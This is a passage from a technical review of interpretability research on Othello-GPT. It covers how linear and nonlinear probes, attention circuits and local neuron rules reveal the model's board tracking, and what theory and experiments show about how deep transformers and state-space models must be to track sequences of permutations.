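The second half of the curve is harder to explain this way. The growing share of empty squares should raise accuracy at high ages, but Li and colleagues saw it fall. The table's estimates put discs at 45% of states at age 20 and 17% at age 40, so errors per disc would have to become about 2.6 times as common for the curve to fall between those ages. The true factor is smaller, because some discs flip much less often than others, so more of them reach a great age than the estimate allows. Part of the increase in errors could come from the stage of the game, since discs of age 40 come from around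 move 50 on average and boards are harder to read late in the game.

The colour of some old discs is also easy to guess. A disc in a corner can never flip, because no square lies beyond it, so it always keeps the colour of the player who placed it. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) classes corner discs as stable, along with edge discs next to a stable disc and interior discs with eight stable neighbours. The edge rule is too broad as stated, since a white disc on A2 next to a black disc on A1 will flip if Black plays A3. But discs that rarely flip are concentrated at high ages, and their colour is usually that of the player who placed them, so they too should raise the right-hand end of the curve.

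### How far simple features go

Garg measured how well one can predict the board without working out any flips. The test used 1,000 random games, with eight positions from each and all 64 squares at every position. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on three sets of features, each including the one before:

1. The first set contains only the move number and the location of the square.
2. The second adds recency: whether the square was among the last four moves, which player took it, and how far it is from the latest move.
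3. The third adds placement: whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would be if discs never flipped.

The first floor, 0.62, agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got independently by always guessing the most common state of each square at each move.

A perfect score is possible here because the moves determine the board, so the headroom is the distance from the floor to 1. Garg reports how much of that distance each probe covers, $(\text{probe}-\text{floor})/(1-\text{floor})$:

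| Features behind the floor | Floor | Nonlinear probe, absolute | Linear probe, absolute | Linear probe, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 96% |
| With recency | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 96% |
| With placement | 0.80 | 45% | −30% | 92% |

The placement floor, which is the accuracy from placement alone, is 0.80 for absolute labels and 0.81 for relative ones. The linear probe with absolute labels scores about 0.74, below that floor. When Garg added the activations to the placement features in a linear probe, accuracy changed by −0.001 with absolute labels and rose by 0.180 with relative ones. A linear probe therefore recovers most of the effect of flips with relative labels and none of it with absolute labels.

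The 45% for the nonlinear probe needs more care. Garg's probes trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and Garg treats their scores as lower bounds. The nonlinear probe reached 89.2%, whereas the best one in the 2022 study reached 98.3%. Set against the same floor, that older score covers about nine tenths of the headroom:

$$\frac{0.983-0.80}{1-0.80}\approx 0.92.$$

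A wide, well-trained probe can thus recover the flips even with absolute labels. The relative linear probe dropped only from 99.6% to 98.6% under Garg's conditions. The two nonlinear probes may differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the exclusive-or account, in which a probe trained on absolute labels has to learn an extra calculation.

Garg's floors are averages over all ages, but the placement floor must vary a lot with age. Each move changes 3.2 squares on average. One of them holds the new disc, which placement gets right. The others hold discs that have just flipped, and the board without flips still shows each of these in the colour of the player who placed it, which is wrong unless the disc has flipped an even number of times. For a square that has never been played, the placement features are always right.

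A weak probe that relied partly on traces of placement would therefore predict the old colour for many newly flipped discs. The age curve would then appear to show delayed updating, even if the activations also contained the new colour in a form the probe had failed to learn. The size of this effect depends on which features count as simple. Garg notes that a floor that included a rough estimate of flips would be higher than 0.80, and the increase would presumably be largest at age 0.

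### Probe capacity and control tasks

Giving the probe more hidden units solves the exclusive-or problem but brings back the worry that the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure that risk. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For comparison, they made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

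A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed the part-of-speech score and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, a common way of restraining networks by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

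Comparisons between conditions can also mislead. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%. The first layer's lead was much larger on the control task, so selectivity was higher on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer. Likewise, if a probe can use traces of the moves more easily at some ages than at others, its accuracy will differ between ages even when the model's board is equally clear.

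*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because random labels make an unnatural task, for which the best possible model is "a pure memorizer". *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and reports that this measure does not need the same tuning of the probe. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report them alongside their probes of a language model's written reasoning.

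The case for an internal board no longer depends on high-capacity probes. With relative labels, linear probes recover the board almost perfectly, and Lee and colleagues' smaller probe does the same with just over half as many weights.

### Updating and forgetting under relative labels

The better labels put a tighter limit on delay. At its best layer, the linear probe of Nanda and colleagues misclassifies 0.4% of squares. Even if all the errors fell on the roughly 5% of squares that have just changed, it would misclassify only 8% of them. So at least 92% of just-changed squares are readable before the next move, compared with a minimum of two thirds for the best absolute probe.

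A matched test by Cao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flips exactly one disc, and for each they found another legal move by the same player that leaves that disc alone. They took 40 positions at each move number from 10 to 34, because they consider move number the strongest nuisance variable. They then probed the activation at the move itself, after the sixth of the eight layers. The probe's log-odds of "mine" over "yours" for that disc differed by 14 on average between the two moves, which is a factor of more than a million in the odds. Both versions have the same history, move number and player to move, so none of these can explain the difference. The average could hide some failures, but the model's activations at this layer normally reflect a flip by the time it predicts the next move.

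The evidence leaves more room for a delay across layers. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, linear probes with relative labels misclassified 9.2% of squares after layer 1 and 0.5% after layer 6. Relative labels remove the exclusive-or problem, so it can't explain this improvement. The errors after layer 1 could be concentrated on squares that have just changed, but the published averages don't separate squares by how recently they changed.

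The evidence for forgetting is weaker than it looks from the 2022 curve, but some remains. Nanda and colleagues also saw accuracy fall late in the game with relative labels, so absolute labels cannot be the whole reason. Mislabelled passes and the general difficulty of late boards might each explain part of that fall. Any forgetting must also be small on average at the best layer, where the probe could misread at most 0.8% of old states if half of all states counted as old.

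Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 age analysis using relative labels. Without one, we can't tell how much of the original curve's rise or fall is due to Othello-GPT itself rather than to the labels or easy guesses.

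## The view that Othello-GPT recomputes the board from the moves at every step

At each move, Othello-GPT has to build a new board from that move and its activations at earlier moves, rather than edit a single board as the words "updating" and "forgetting" suggest. The earlier activations never change, so old records can't fade. If the model builds the board less accurately for discs of some ages than for others, the age curve will bend even though no stored board has gone out of date.

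Building a board this way is awkward because attention in each layer takes its input from the layer below. Suppose every column has a complete board after layer 6. Column 20 can't use column 19's complete board until layer 7, when its own is already finished, so it has to build its board from unfinished ones. Flips make this harder, because which discs a move flips depends on who owns the discs at that moment, and therefore on all the earlier flips. A component that worked out each move's flips exactly would need its own outputs for earlier moves as inputs, and a transformer can't feed a layer's output back into the same layer.

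Each column therefore recomputes the board using partial results from earlier columns, rather than starting again from the bare list of moves, and training encourages this. Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to the readable board in their own six-layer Othello model. For squares with no bearing on the next legal move, the contribution from predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74). The contribution from predicting later moves was positive (0.55 to 3.05), though sharing weights between positions probably contributed more. These figures come from a single training run and 16 central squares. In a toy task that needs two attention steps in sequence, small transformers failed to learn at all when the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions to earlier ones.

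### Finding the filled squares

Before the first attention step, a column contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained to tell empty squares from filled ones is 76.8% accurate at this point and 98.9% accurate immediately after the step.

They traced the improvement to the model's weights. The token for a move $m$ enters the model as a vector $\mathrm{Emb}(m)$. An attention head $h$ passes it to later columns after multiplying it by two learned matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$:

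$$\mathrm{played}_h(m) = \mathrm{Emb}(m)\,V_h\,O_h.$$

Nanda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, so the first layer's heads send each move to later columns as a vector that means, roughly, "this square is not empty".

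To check this on real activations, they took 4,569 partial games that included a move on A4 and replaced that move with another that kept the game legal. They then measured how much each head's output changed the probe's probability that A4 was empty. Which heads responded depended on which player had moved there. This is a causal test of what the heads output, since only the input differs. The evidence that the model uses this information comes from the edits that erase discs.

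The route also depends on when a player filled the square. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the 2024 report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, describes a "move detector" for each playable square. This is a single neuron in the first MLP that fires only when a player has just filled that square. For a square filled one move earlier, most of the signal comes from one attention head, and for a square filled two moves earlier, it comes from another. Other heads spread their attention over all of one player's earlier moves and probably handle squares filled before that. The author checked the detectors and the head for one move earlier by hand in about 20 games each, and the head for two moves earlier in several games. The explanation for older moves remains a conjecture.

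So even the simplest fact about a square reaches the current column by different routes at ages 0, 1 and 2. The 98.9% average could hide a difference in accuracy between these ages. An error rate of 1.1% is about 0.7 squares per position, and most of those errors could fall on the square that the latest move filled, because the probe reads the activation before the move detectors act.

### Telling the two players' moves apart

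Because the players usually alternate, a head that attends to every second move picks out one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that heads 4 and 7 in the first layer attend only to one player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to the other's. The same two groups appear in the working note on blank squares.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a LessWrong post based on a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) reports that most heads throughout the model follow this pattern. A few others attend mainly to the first or latest move. Most heads also attend less to distant moves.

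Maar found that attention barely depends on which moves the players make. Over 200 games, the attention weights had an average variance of only 0.0007. This is larger than it sounds, because the weights themselves are small. The variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 30 moves gives each of them 0.033. But if the weights depend mostly on distance, a column gets roughly the same blend of earlier columns in every game, weighted towards recent ones, and has little ability to pick out the move that last changed a particular disc.

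A pass disrupts this arrangement because one player then moves twice in a row. This puts every earlier move at the wrong distance, so a head that attends to every second move attends to the other player's earlier moves instead. Yet Othello-GPT's predictions are only slightly worse right after a pass. Some other part of the model must correct for the shift, but none of these analyses explains how.

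### Marking the discs that just flipped

The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes detect the flipped discs with an F1 score of 74.8% after layer 1, 94.8% after layer 4 and 97.1% after layer 6. Nanda and colleagues call this unexpected, since a transformer has no loop that could apply these changes to the previous board.

To test whether the mark affects the model's predictions, they chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. They then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so the edit does affect the predictions. This is a 71% reduction, compared with 96% from adding an owner direction in their main experiment.

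It is less clear that the edit acts through a separate "flipped" signal. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", so a probe trained to find flipped discs may pick up part of the "yours" direction. Maar made the two directions orthogonal for one analysis, which suggests they were not orthogonal to begin with. Subtracting the original "flipped" direction may therefore have directly changed the model's representation of who owns the disc.

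Probes can also recover the board as it was before the latest move. In a smaller model trained on 6×6 Othello, linear probes read the previous board almost as well as the current one, and a further probe finds the squares that the latest move captured. This could look like evidence that the old board survives next to the new one, but a probe can get the old board from the new one and a list of changes. Let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine", $-1$ for "yours" and $0$ for empty, from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Let $f=1$ if the latest move flipped the square and $p=1$ if it filled it, with both $0$ otherwise. In a game without passes, the square's state before that move, from the same viewpoint, was

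$$r_{\text{before}} = r + 2f + p.$$

A flipped disc has changed from $+1$ to $-1$, and the square of a new disc has changed from $0$ to $-1$. All three terms on the right are linearly readable, so their sum should be too. We would therefore expect a previous-board probe to work well even if the model represents only the current board and the latest changes.

### Many local rules

Lin and colleagues studied how the model computes whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". Their best guess is that it adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and has no single compact procedure, although they can't rule out that it has learned one as well.

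The probe's reading of an individual square often rose and fell over the first five layers before settling, as one would expect if many imperfect rules each pushed it one way or the other. The probe was trained on a late layer but used on all of them, so some of the movement could come from a poor fit in earlier layers. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained separately on different layers have similar directions.

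The most detailed example is L1N421, a neuron in the second layer (the layer number in its name counts from zero). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another of the project's working notes, follows it through a game. After the first layer, the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After the second, it correctly classifies C4 as "yours". The note breaks this change down by neuron and attributes about 37% of it to L1N421. About 60% of that neuron's activation comes from the move just played on A4. The rule "a move on A4 makes the squares next in line yours" therefore explains 20–25% of the change.

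A move on A4 doesn't always capture discs along the line B4, C4, D4. In 13 of the 50 games the author examined, B4 or C4 did not become "yours":

- In six games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed silent. A neuron in the first layer blocks it when B4 is empty, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier moves. The author didn't trace the equivalent check for C4.
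- In seven games, neither square was empty but at least one of them was still "mine". The neuron fired anyway and pushed the reading the wrong way.

In six of those seven games, the probe gave the right answer with confidence only after layer 4 or 5, a delay across layers that the model corrected before predicting the next move. The latest move had not changed the discs in question, but a rule it triggered disturbed the reading of their older state. At layer 3, this could look like forgetting, although the same column has the right answer a few layers later. More generally, an old disc may be hard to read in a lower layer because of a nearby move rather than because of its age.

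The account of L1N421 is exploratory. The author worked out the neuron's inputs and outputs but didn't switch it off to see whether the board or the predictions changed. Lin and colleagues ran such tests on other neurons, which respond to lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Switching off these neurons in layers 4 to 7 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03%. In layer 8, switching them off raised the corresponding move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to lower the probability of legal moves that would otherwise get too much.

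Maar tried to directly test the rules for flipping discs. Each rule specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. Maar assigned neurons to these rules by comparing their average activations when a rule did and didn't apply. For each move, Maar then replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except for the neurons whose rules applied. If the rules were right, the model should still have flipped the correct discs. In most layers it did no better than when Maar replaced all the activations, and it improved only in later layers, where many neurons kept their original activations. Maar takes this as mild evidence against simple rules in single neurons, but tested only one kind of rule and acknowledges that the code may have had a bug.

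*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives stronger evidence that the model uses rules, though mostly for something other than computing the board. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the flipped discs. In the sixth layer, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

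They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to one line of discs. When that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. Both figures leave out the middle 4×4 area, where the contrast was weaker. The neurons therefore affect the model's predictions, but the small share of large drops suggests that the model has other ways to find the same moves.

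These neurons are concentrated in layers 6 and 7, where the model mostly turns a board into legal moves. The evidence is thinner for the lower layers, where the model computes the board. Of the four neurons that best detect a flip at G2, two write that the disc is "yours" and the other two do something else. So a neuron that responds to a flip doesn't necessarily update the board.

A long list of rules might still have a short description. A reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues compares the question to circuit complexity, the study of how large a fixed network of logic gates a task requires. In that field, a family of circuits is called uniform if a single program can generate all of them. If a short program could likewise generate Othello-GPT's rules, calling them a bag of heuristics would understate how orderly they are. The rule that neuron L1N421 implements doesn't apply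 to other parts of the board, but other neurons could implement versions of it there.

### Copying colours from earlier columns

Local rules of this kind handle the latest move. The current column also needs the colours of the discs that the move did not flip, and Maar proposes that attention copies these from earlier columns. Maar calls this mechanism the "previous color circuit" and describes it as a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

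In this proposal, each head takes what earlier columns contain about a disc's owner and writes it into the current column, changing "mine" to "yours" where the viewpoint has changed. The result is a weighted average over earlier moves. Recent columns count for more because they get more attention, and columns where the disc flipped count for more because the "flipped" direction has the largest effect on what the heads write. The average therefore tends towards the colour the disc got when it last flipped. If one column has the wrong colour, the others can outweigh it.

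Maar follows the disc on D3 through the second layer at position 19. The probe first reads the disc as "yours". Attention changes this to "mine", the disc's state just before the latest move, apparently because column 16 marks D3 as flipped. The MLP then marks D3 as flipped and changes it back to "yours", which is correct because the latest move flipped it. A single neuron is responsible for this last step. A probe placed between attention and the MLP would have made an *old-value error*, giving an earlier value of the right variable instead of its current one. Here the old value is an intermediate step in computing the new one.

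To measure how much of attention the proposal explains, Maar reduced the activations to their average and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped". Maar then passed them through each attention layer and compared the colours in the output with those in the real output. Over 64,000 games, the colours matched for 81.8% of discs, compared with about 50% for guessing between two colours. The "flipped" direction alone gave 76.8%. Agreement varied a lot with the layer, the position and whether the square was on the rim of the board, reaching 97% for some combinations.

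These numbers compare the circuit with the model's own attention output, which may be wrong, so they don't measure how well the circuit tracks the real board. Maar also didn't test whether the model could still predict legal moves from the reduced activations. Removing part of an activation is an intervention, but here it tests only one step of the computation.

Maar did measure the effect on predictions in another experiment. The last MLP's input is normally the sum of everything that earlier layers have written in the current column, but Maar kept only the output of layer 1 and of the last attention layer. On 1,024 games, the share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, so nearly all the information the last MLP uses can reach it through attention. Attention can also read the current column, so the last attention layer may be passing on a board that the column has already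 built. That would fit the finding by Brodjian and colleagues that cutting the top two layers off from earlier moves does little harm in their model.

### An age effect without a stored board

A simplified version of the copying circuit is enough to produce an age curve that rises and then falls. Take a disc that last flipped $k$ moves ago and had the other colour for a long time before that. Let one attention step add up what the earlier columns contain about its colour. The column $j$ moves back gets the weight

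$$w_j = (1-\lambda)\lambda^{\,j-1},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that weights shrink with distance and add up to 1. The column where the disc flipped gets a bonus of $\beta$ times its weight. If evidence for the current colour counts as positive and evidence for the old colour as negative, the total for $k\ge 1$ is

$$S(k) = (1-\lambda^k) - \lambda^k + \beta(1-\lambda)\lambda^{\,k-1}.$$

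The first term comes from the columns since the flip, the second from the columns before it, and the third from the bonus. At age 0, every earlier column has the old colour, so $S(0)=-1$ and the MLP has to reverse the result. With $\lambda=0.8$, the formula gives:

| Age of the disc's colour | Weak flip mark ($\beta=5$) | Strong flip mark ($\beta=15$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
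| 2 | 0.52 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

With a weak mark, the evidence for the current colour keeps growing as more columns agree on it, which would look like slow updating. With a strong mark, the evidence jumps after age 0 and then declines, because the column with the mark gets less attention as it moves further back. This pattern would look like delayed updating followed by forgetting. For this value of $\lambda$, the pattern switches at $\beta=8$. In both cases the earlier columns are correct and unchanged, and only their weights in the sum differ.

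The invented numbers show only that the shape is possible. Even with a strong mark, the evidence levels off at 1 and never turns negative, so accuracy would fall with age only if noise from other sources were large enough to matter. The real model also repeats the copying over several layers. A direct test would block attention from the current column to the column where a disc last flipped. If the copying account is right, this should reduce accuracy most for recently flipped discs, because few other columns have their current colour.

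The copying account may also explain errors late in the game. Maar plotted the probe's accuracy for each layer and position, leaving out empty squares. In every layer, accuracy is very high up to some position and then falls. A layer that builds on unfinished boards will pass on their mistakes, and later columns have more flips to account for. Since the oldest discs are all in these late columns, position alone could explain part of the decline in the 2022 curve. Maar's plot doesn't separate discs by age, so it can't show how much.

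## How transformers combine a series of changes across layers

Othello makes it hard to see how a transformer combines many changes, because the effect of each move depends on the board. Shuffling objects is simpler because every action has a fixed effect, and the only difficulty is that there are many actions and their order matters. If three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

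In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on lists of 100 such actions. Each action was a permutation (a rearrangement) of three or five objects, and the model had to give the current order after every action. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text. Unlike Othello-GPT, whose training data contained no boards, these models were trained with the correct state at every position, so the study shows how transformers track a state when they are directly trained to do so.

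### Four possible algorithms

Let $a_t$ be the action at position $t$, and let $s_t = a_1a_2\cdots a_t$ be the combined effect of all actions so far, applied from left to right. Permutations are associative, so $(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$ gives the same result as applying the four actions one at a time. A model can therefore combine neighbouring actions before it knows what came earlier. Li, Guo and Andreas considered four algorithms:

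- **Sequential.** Each layer applies one more action. Position 2 has its state after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2, and so on. A list of 100 actions would take 99 layers.
- **Parallel.** The model finds the state in a fixed number of layers, however long the list. This is possible for three objects, because two running counts determine their order: the number of swaps modulo 2 and the number of rotations modulo 3, with each swap reversing the direction of rotation. Nobody knows a similar method for five objects.
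- **Associative.** Each layer joins two neighbouring blocks of actions into one, so the number of actions that a position has combined doubles with every layer.
- **Parity-associative.** The model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (the parity), which rules out half of the possible orders. It finds the rest of the answer by joining blocks.

They told these apart with linear probes and with *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a list of actions and on a corrupted copy with a different first action. They then repeated the corrupted run, but at one layer restored the activations from the original run, from the first position up to some position $t$. If this brings back the original answer, the restored part contains what the model needs from the first action. Repeating the test at each layer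 shows how far along the list that information has moved by that layer.

| Algorithm | Accuracy of a state probe | Positions to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Rises steadily with each layer | One more per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Only the first, then suddenly the whole list |
| Associative | Roughly doubles with each layer | Twice as many per layer |
| Parity-associative | Roughly doubles, with parity readable early | Twice as many per layer, but without recovering parity in higher layers |

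### Eight actions in three layers

With eight actions, the associative algorithm fills the last position as follows:

| After layer | Position 8 holds | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | $a_8$ | |
| 1 | $a_7a_8$ | position 7 |
| 2 | $a_5a_6a_7a_8$ | position 6 |
| 3 | $a_1a_2\cdots a_8$ | position 4 |

After layer $l$, position $t$ holds the product of the last $2^l$ actions, or of all $t$ actions if $t < 2^l$. Combining eight actions takes three layers, and combining 100 takes seven.

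After layer 2, position 4 has its full state, but position 8 has only the combined effect of the last four actions. That effect might include moving the object in first place to third, but it doesn't identify the object. A state probe at this layer would be right at positions 1 to 4 and could do little better than guess at positions 5 to 8. Its accuracy drops because the later positions don't yet include the effects of the earliest actions, though from this layer alone the drop could look like forgetting. One layer later, the probe would be right at all eight positions.

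The position to patch changes from layer to layer in the same way. The first action's contribution to the final answer is at position 1 in the input, position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. If the first action is corrupted, restoring only position 1 after layer 1 would not change the answer, because position 2 has already taken in the corrupted action.

### What the models learned

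Every model that Li, Guo and Andreas analysed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of the fully parallel method, even with three objects, where the parallel method would have worked. State probes improved roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and breaking the results down by length confirmed that higher layers solved longer lists.

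Attention patterns gave further evidence. In the associative models, positions attended to increasingly distant positions, forming a rough tree. The parity-associative models had heads that favoured actions with odd parity, which a model needs to count. In the three-object task, one of these heads favoured them at about 90% of the lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

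The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two algorithms a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each one. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from random weights usually learned the parity version. Training a model to predict parity first made it more likely to learn the parity version. So two networks with the same architecture and task can have different layer-by-layer curves.

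Around the second layer of the parity-associative models, a probe for the order of three objects gave the right answer a probability of about one third, compared with one sixth for guessing. A probe could get this result from parity alone, because knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model has an approximate version of the whole state.

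Li, Guo and Andreas caution that each pattern is necessary for its algorithm but doesn't prove that the model uses that algorithm. The model's actual computation may be messier, and they leave open whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

The models were almost perfect on lists up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Associative models generally handled longer lists. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full order did. Li, Guo and Andreas also trained five models on lists that grew in stages. All five learned to handle 25 actions, but only the two associative ones could then handle 50 without more training.

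Because the oldest states occur only at late positions, an abrupt failure like this could look like a gradual decline on an age curve.

### When the latest event is enough

Whether an event's age matters in itself depends on what the event does to the old value. Suppose there are five boxes with one object in each. The event "put a key in box 2, replacing what was there" *overwrites* the old value, so a model can determine what is in box 2 from the latest such event alone. The event "swap the contents of boxes 2 and 4" *composes* with earlier events, because box 2 now holds whatever was in box 4, which may depend on an earlier swap, and so on back to the start.

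Suppose a layer can use only the last $w$ events in a sequence of $t$, with no summary of anything earlier. For a value that last changed $k$ events ago,

$$\text{overwriting: readable if } k < w, \qquad \text{composing: readable if } t \le w.$$

A model that overwrites old values can easily read a value that has just changed, but its accuracy drops for values that last changed many events ago. If the model instead composes the changes, then once the sequence is too long, a value that changed one event ago is as hard to read as any other. An overwriting model can avoid its limit on age if an attention head attends directly to the latest relevant event, however old it is.

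Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that one transformer layer is enough to track a memory that events can reset, or a simple counter. Presses of a light switch combine, since each one reverses the current state, but their order doesn't matter, so the model can count them and check whether the total is odd.

Some worlds mix the two. Liu and colleagues studied a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect. Once we know that the walker was at a wall, only the steps since then matter. Some attention heads in their trained models located the last time the walker was at a wall.

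Which case applies can also depend on how an event is described. Chess players usually write a move with the name of the piece, so "Qc7" puts a queen on c7. Computer notation such as "c8c7" gives only the two squares, so identifying the piece now on c7 requires knowing what was on c8. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that tracking a board from computer notation is as hard as tracking permutations of five objects, and notes that the usual notation may make it easier.

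### Where an Othello flip fits

An Othello flip overwrites the colour of a disc but composes in deciding which discs to flip. Let $c_t(q)$ be the contents of square $q$ after move $m_t$, and let $p_t$ be the colour of the player who made that move. Then

$$c_t(q)=\begin{cases}p_t & \text{if } q\in F(m_t,c_{t-1}),\\ c_{t-1}(q) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the set of squares that the move fills or flips. The new colour does not depend on the old one, so the latest change to a square settles its colour. But $F$ depends on the previous board, so finding the latest change to a square may take the whole history.

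If earlier columns already mark which discs each move flipped, the current column needs only the latest mark for each square. Maar's copying circuit works roughly like this. Producing the marks is harder. A missed flip leaves one disc with the wrong colour and can also make later moves seem to flip the wrong discs. The next flip that the model registers on that square corrects its colour, whereas a swap would only move the mistake elsewhere. We therefore expect both age and position to affect accuracy in Othello.

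Othello-GPT is unlikely to use the associative algorithm for whole boards. Any sequence of permutations of five objects combines into one of 120 permutations, but the combined effect of four Othello moves depends on the starting board and has no known description that is similarly short. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any finite system with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, but their construction needs activations whose size grows with the number of possible states. The squares of an Othello board can be filled in up to about $10^{30}$ ways, and Othello-GPT's activations have 512 numbers. It more plausibly tracks the board within that limit by using the local rules and partial copying that researchers have found in it.

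### How depth limits composition

Computer scientists compare such problems by the depth of the circuits needed to solve them. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of constant depth can solve. Tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily many shuffles.

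For sequences of limited length, what matters is how many layers a model needs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. They recorded the last position $n$ at which the best model of each depth $d$ was at least 95% accurate, and fitted

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8.$$

Doubling the number of actions a model can track therefore takes about five more layers. By this formula, 12 layers can track about 55 actions and 24 layers about 310. The exact numbers depend on training. For example, the 12-layer models of Li, Guo and Andreas tracked about 100 actions. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the size of the activations added only about seven actions.

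A model may also fail well before it reaches the limit set by its depth. Liu and colleagues found that transformers could learn the light-switch task but failed when the number of presses was unusual for their training data. This would happen if the models counted the presses and had learned which counts are odd or even only for familiar counts. A recurrent network, which processes one event at a time and carries a state forward, made no errors on the same tests.

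### Models that carry a state

A recurrent model seems better suited to this problem because it can apply each event to its stored state. But a classical recurrent network is slow to train, since each step has to wait for the one before. Newer designs make the update linear so that computers can process a long sequence in parallel:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the stored state, $x_t$ is the input, and the matrix $A_t$ determines what happens to the old state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two popular designs, S4 and Mamba, have the same $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit as transformers. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrices vary with the input but are diagonal, so they only rescale each number in the state separately. Their product is therefore the same in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on the order.

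Their experiments supported this. A one-layer classical recurrent network learned to track permutations at every length tested, as did a linear model with unrestricted, input-dependent matrices. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer.

Small changes to $A_t$ can make a large difference. DeltaNet, another linear design, uses $A_t = I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top$, where $k_t$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta_t$ originally lies between 0 and 1. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, show what happens with $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

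$$I-kk^\top=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix averages two stored values and loses the difference between them, while the second swaps them. Allowing $\beta_t$ to reach 2 therefore lets the model perform an exact swap, which gives $A_t$ a negative eigenvalue. Merrill, Li and colleagues point out that several large models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use the related Gated DeltaNet without this extension.

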